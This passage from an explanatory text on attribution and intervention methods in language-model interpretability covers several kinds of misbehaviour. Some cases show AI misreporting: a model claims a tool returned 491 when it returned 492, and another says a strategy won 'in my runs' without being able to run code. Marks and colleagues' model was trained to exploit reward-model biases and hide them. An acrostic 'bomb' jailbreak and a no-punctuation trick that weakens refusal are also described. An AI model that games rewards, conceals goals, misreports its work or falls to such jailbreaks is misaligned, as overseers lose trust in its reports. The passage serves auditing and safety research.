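Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal. Some of its training text described a fictional study of biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's replies during training. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

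Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in discussions of the fictional study or its biases. But it was also active in all 100 short dialogues formatted as exchanges between a human and an assistant. When the researchers removed the formatting from these 100 questions and statements, the feature was active in only one.

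The graphs for several biased replies gave credit to this feature and a few related ones. The researchers then inhibited those features:

| Biased behaviour | Rewarded in training | Normal | With the features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
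| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The soup question shows why the size of a share can mislead. In its graph, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. Stronger paths ran from general cooking features, which training had apparently tied to chocolate directly. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer. A small contribution can decide between two close candidates. If "chocolate" led by 0.3 logits, for example, removing a contribution of 0.5 would change the answer however much the other paths added. (Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, so the effects may be larger than those of simply removing it.)

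Frozen attention could have hidden part of the bias features' influence here too. If the features made later heads attend to the word "soup", the graph would not attribute that effect to them. The inhibition results are good evidence that the features influenced the replies, but the researchers already knew the hidden goal, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have.

### When attention is free to respond

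In another case, a user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku began to comply, then started its second sentence with "However" and refused. The graph attributed "However" partly to features that mark the start of a new sentence.

When attention was frozen, setting these features to zero mostly stopped the model from writing "However", and it refused directly instead. When attention could change, setting them to zero made the model continue complying. The first result suggests that the features affect only the wording of the refusal, while the second suggests that the refusal depends on them. The second result is the better guide to the model's behaviour, since attention isn't frozen when people use the model.

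Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the key mechanism works through attention and is missing from their graphs. They also predicted that if the model needs to start a new sentence to refuse, asking it not to use punctuation would delay the refusal. When they tested this on a new prompt, the request made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

### Attributions in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports a test in which a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model said the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis had found features related to bugs and deception, so the investigators wanted to know whether the model intended to deceive. The card includes an attribution graph that bears directly on this question.

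The graph contained two competing paths. One started at a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. The other started at a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active where the model had computed the answer while reading the question. The second path outweighed the first, and Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to its earlier answer, not that it had set out to deceive.

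But features related to deception became active just after the model wrote 491. The investigators also applied an *activation oracle*, a model fine-tuned to describe internal activations in words, to those later tokens, and its output described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model recognized the discrepancy only after writing the number.

The timing supports this interpretation, because activity that begins after an answer can't have caused it. The graph is also good evidence of where 491 came from, but weaker evidence of why the model relied on its own answer and attributed it to the tool. A motive to cover up the error could have worked by directing attention to the earlier answer, and the path from that answer to the output might show no sign of that motive. The card's account of the incident includes no intervention that would distinguish these possibilities,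 such as suppressing deception features before the model answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses readouts of activations instead of attributions in its white-box analysis. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a written explanation, and a Claude-based investigator looks for differences between these explanations and what the model wrote. In one transcript from an early version, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run code. The explanations of the activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

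Anthropic found several such patterns but judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. This kind of readout can reveal something the model's own account leaves out. It doesn't measure how much the represented information contributed to the reply, so an investigator would still need to intervene on that information to find out whether it affected the reply.

### How often attribution explains a real failure

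Researchers chose the cases above for publication. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead took its cases from failures on standard benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters.

For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and for a better alternative. They accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path and the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the alternative's. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the two logits.

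| Benchmark | Tests | Failures collected | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures had no single substitute token that met the standard, so they dropped out before the attribution began. Many errors probably build up over several steps, and Tan and colleagues suggest that future work contrast phrases or reasoning steps.

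For the remaining cases, they first looked at a heatmap of scores for the input tokens. In their detailed analysis of 57 cases from the three benchmarks without agents, the heatmap left 23 unexplained. They then built graphs that traced scores between layers, which explained some of the 23 but left many of the mathematics failures unexplained. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit after approximating 1.0175 to the 20th power. A graph that treats each layer's whole vector as one node can't show much about that arithmetic.

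The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. For example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model used a comma anyway. The word "commas" got no credit for opposing the comma in that model, but it did in a larger model that preferred the correct token.

This diagnosis is plausible, but the score alone doesn't establish it. AttnLRP can undervalue words that steer attention, so a low score can mean either that the model ignored an instruction or that the method failed to credit it. Whether a heatmap "explains" a failure is also partly a matter of judgment. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterward, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases they labelled.

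A masking test gives firmer evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with ordinary gradients. Both versions of relevance propagation succeeded every time. The attributions therefore helped find words that supported an error, although moving a model away from one wrong token doesn't guarantee a correct reply.

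### Agreement and validity

An attribution could instead have to meet a standard that its users state in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it satisfies two conditions for a stated family of interventions:

- *Agreement.* The attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ, so that |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Here Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change implied by the scores.
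- *Validity.* Training prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.

In the example at the start, freezing the gate predicts a change of 0 from removing the inference. The actual change is 2, so that sum passes only if the tolerance is at least 2.

Validity addresses the problem that most removal tests use unrealistic inputs. Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, and trained it to restore randomly masked tokens. Masking a word later then produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

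Steerling-8B also has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so changing one concept in this layer changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. At this model size, the layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

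The main argument for this standard is that it makes an attribution falsifiable, because anyone can run the stated interventions and compare the results with the predictions. The standard also requires researchers to say which changes their scores do not cover.

But an attribution could exactly predict the effects of interventions at the concept layer and still miss the gated inference. Suppose the transformer multiplies the content by the gate before the concept layer. The concept for the reply's content would then contribute 2, and the concept for a minor might contribute 0. Changing the concept for a minor at that layer would have no effect, as its score predicts, because the multiplication has already happened. Masking the words that reveal the user's age could expose the effect, because the whole model would run again, including the multiplication. The attribution's usefulness therefore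 depends on which interventions are in the family, and the two conditions don't specify that.

The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score could correctly predict the effect of changing it, but an auditor looking for gender information could miss it because of the label. Their full definition of an interpretable model therefore also requires accurate labels and attributed parts that cover a stated fraction of the output. Most existing models lack this concept layer and were not trained on masked prompts, so few interventions on them would count as valid.

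### Joint removal and stability

How well an attribution predicts the effect of removing several parts together is a good criterion when redundancy is likely, or when someone plans to change many parts at once. But scores that fit the removal of several redundant parts can be wrong about removing just one, so this criterion is poorly suited to deciding whether a single sentence was enough to change a reply.

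Another option is to compute the attribution under several equally exact conventions and trust only what stays the same. In the gated example, the inference would get a share of 0 under one convention and −2 under the other. The zero therefore isn't safe to report alone, even if nobody knows which convention is right. This check requires only a few more backward passes.

Comparing conventions has a weakness, which is that they can all miss the same effect. Two methods that freeze attention may both show that a sentence had no effect, because neither measures its influence on attention. The comparison also has to be limited to certain conventions, because arbitrary exact sums can give a part almost any share. A share may also vary because of a real interaction, as it does for the gate, so an unstable result should be tested with an intervention rather than discarded.

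Tan and colleagues checked a different kind of stability. For 12 failures, they replaced the better alternative token with other plausible ones. On average, 7.5 of the 10 tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. Their diagnoses are therefore less dependent on the exact contrast, but this check doesn't test the rules for dividing credit.

### Moving an internal state to another prompt

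Investigators often claim that a part has a specific role, such as "this head selects subtraction", and not just that it mattered. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each to test whether the usual evidence supports such claims. If a head's activation carries a request to add, copying it into a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add.

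One set of five heads in a Qwen model looked promising for prompts about adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on these prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. A simple classifier could extract task information from heads selected in this way. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

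Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying the activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The copied activation had transferred something general about the context. Without the second experiment, the first could have been mistaken for evidence that it transferred addition.

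None of the heads or groups of heads tested in this way transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not conclude that no transferable state exists. In one check, a known task vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The method can therefore detect some transferable states, but its failures on explicit requests are harder to interpret.

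Features sometimes do better than heads. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features have a similar role in both prompts.

Transfer is a demanding criterion and isn't always the right one. An attention head may have been essential to one reply even if its output doesn't have the same effect in other contexts. Transfer matters to someone who plans to edit the head in a deployed model, but an investigator reconstructing a single incident doesn't need it.

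### Which criterion for which task

| Task | What the attribution should predict | Useful warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of an incident | The effect of replacing the suspected cause in that prompt, with everything else free to respond | The share changes with the convention |
| Choosing an edit | The joint effect of all the planned changes, including on new prompts | The edit works only on the prompt used to find it |
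| Clearing a model of a suspected motive | No effect of the motive, by any route, on any prompt that matters | A large unexplained remainder |

Finding a cause is the easiest of the three because an attribution only has to provide candidates. If it lists ten phrases and replacing one of them reverses the decision, the other nine waste little more than the time taken to test them. The unfaithful reasoning about the cosine is a good example, since one change to the hint was enough to confirm the main suspicion.

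An edit has to work on prompts the investigator hasn't seen, and it shouldn't damage unrelated abilities. Accurate attribution scores for one prompt don't guarantee either. The hidden-goal experiments provide better evidence because the same features influenced replies about poems and law schools.

### Why a zero share can't clear a model

Clearing a model requires evidence that something is absent, but freezing can produce a zero even when it is present. With the gate frozen, the inference that a user is a minor gets a share of zero on every prompt, even if the model halves the score for every child. Averaging over more prompts can't correct this error, because it occurs on all of them.

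A share can also be zero because the motive wasn't active. If the model takes a user for an adult, then m = 0 and both sums assign the inference a share of zero, though the model would still treat a minor differently. Lindsey and colleagues describe a related gap in the bomb case, where the graphs couldn't show why the features behind a refusal hadn't activated sooner. An attribution describes only one run, so it can't by itself establish that a model lacks a motive, which is also a claim about runs that haven't happened.

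Removal tests avoid the first problem but have their own limits. A backup can hide the effect of removing a part, and a small sample may miss a rare behaviour. In one of Quirke's experiments, an intervention never produced the predicted answer in 32 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reached 10.9%. By the same calculation, about 370 trials without a success would bring the upper limit below 1%, and that limit would apply only to prompts like those tested.

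The more reliably a search detects real problems, the more it should reassure us when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses a method that would detect it 25% of the time, with no false alarms. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 7.7%. If the method would detect the motive 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues expect an empty result from their current methods to provide only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous.

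Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training models with known motives and asking auditors who haven't been told the motives to find them. The model that Marks and colleagues trained is suitable for such a test. But a planted motive may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so the measured rate would probably be too high.
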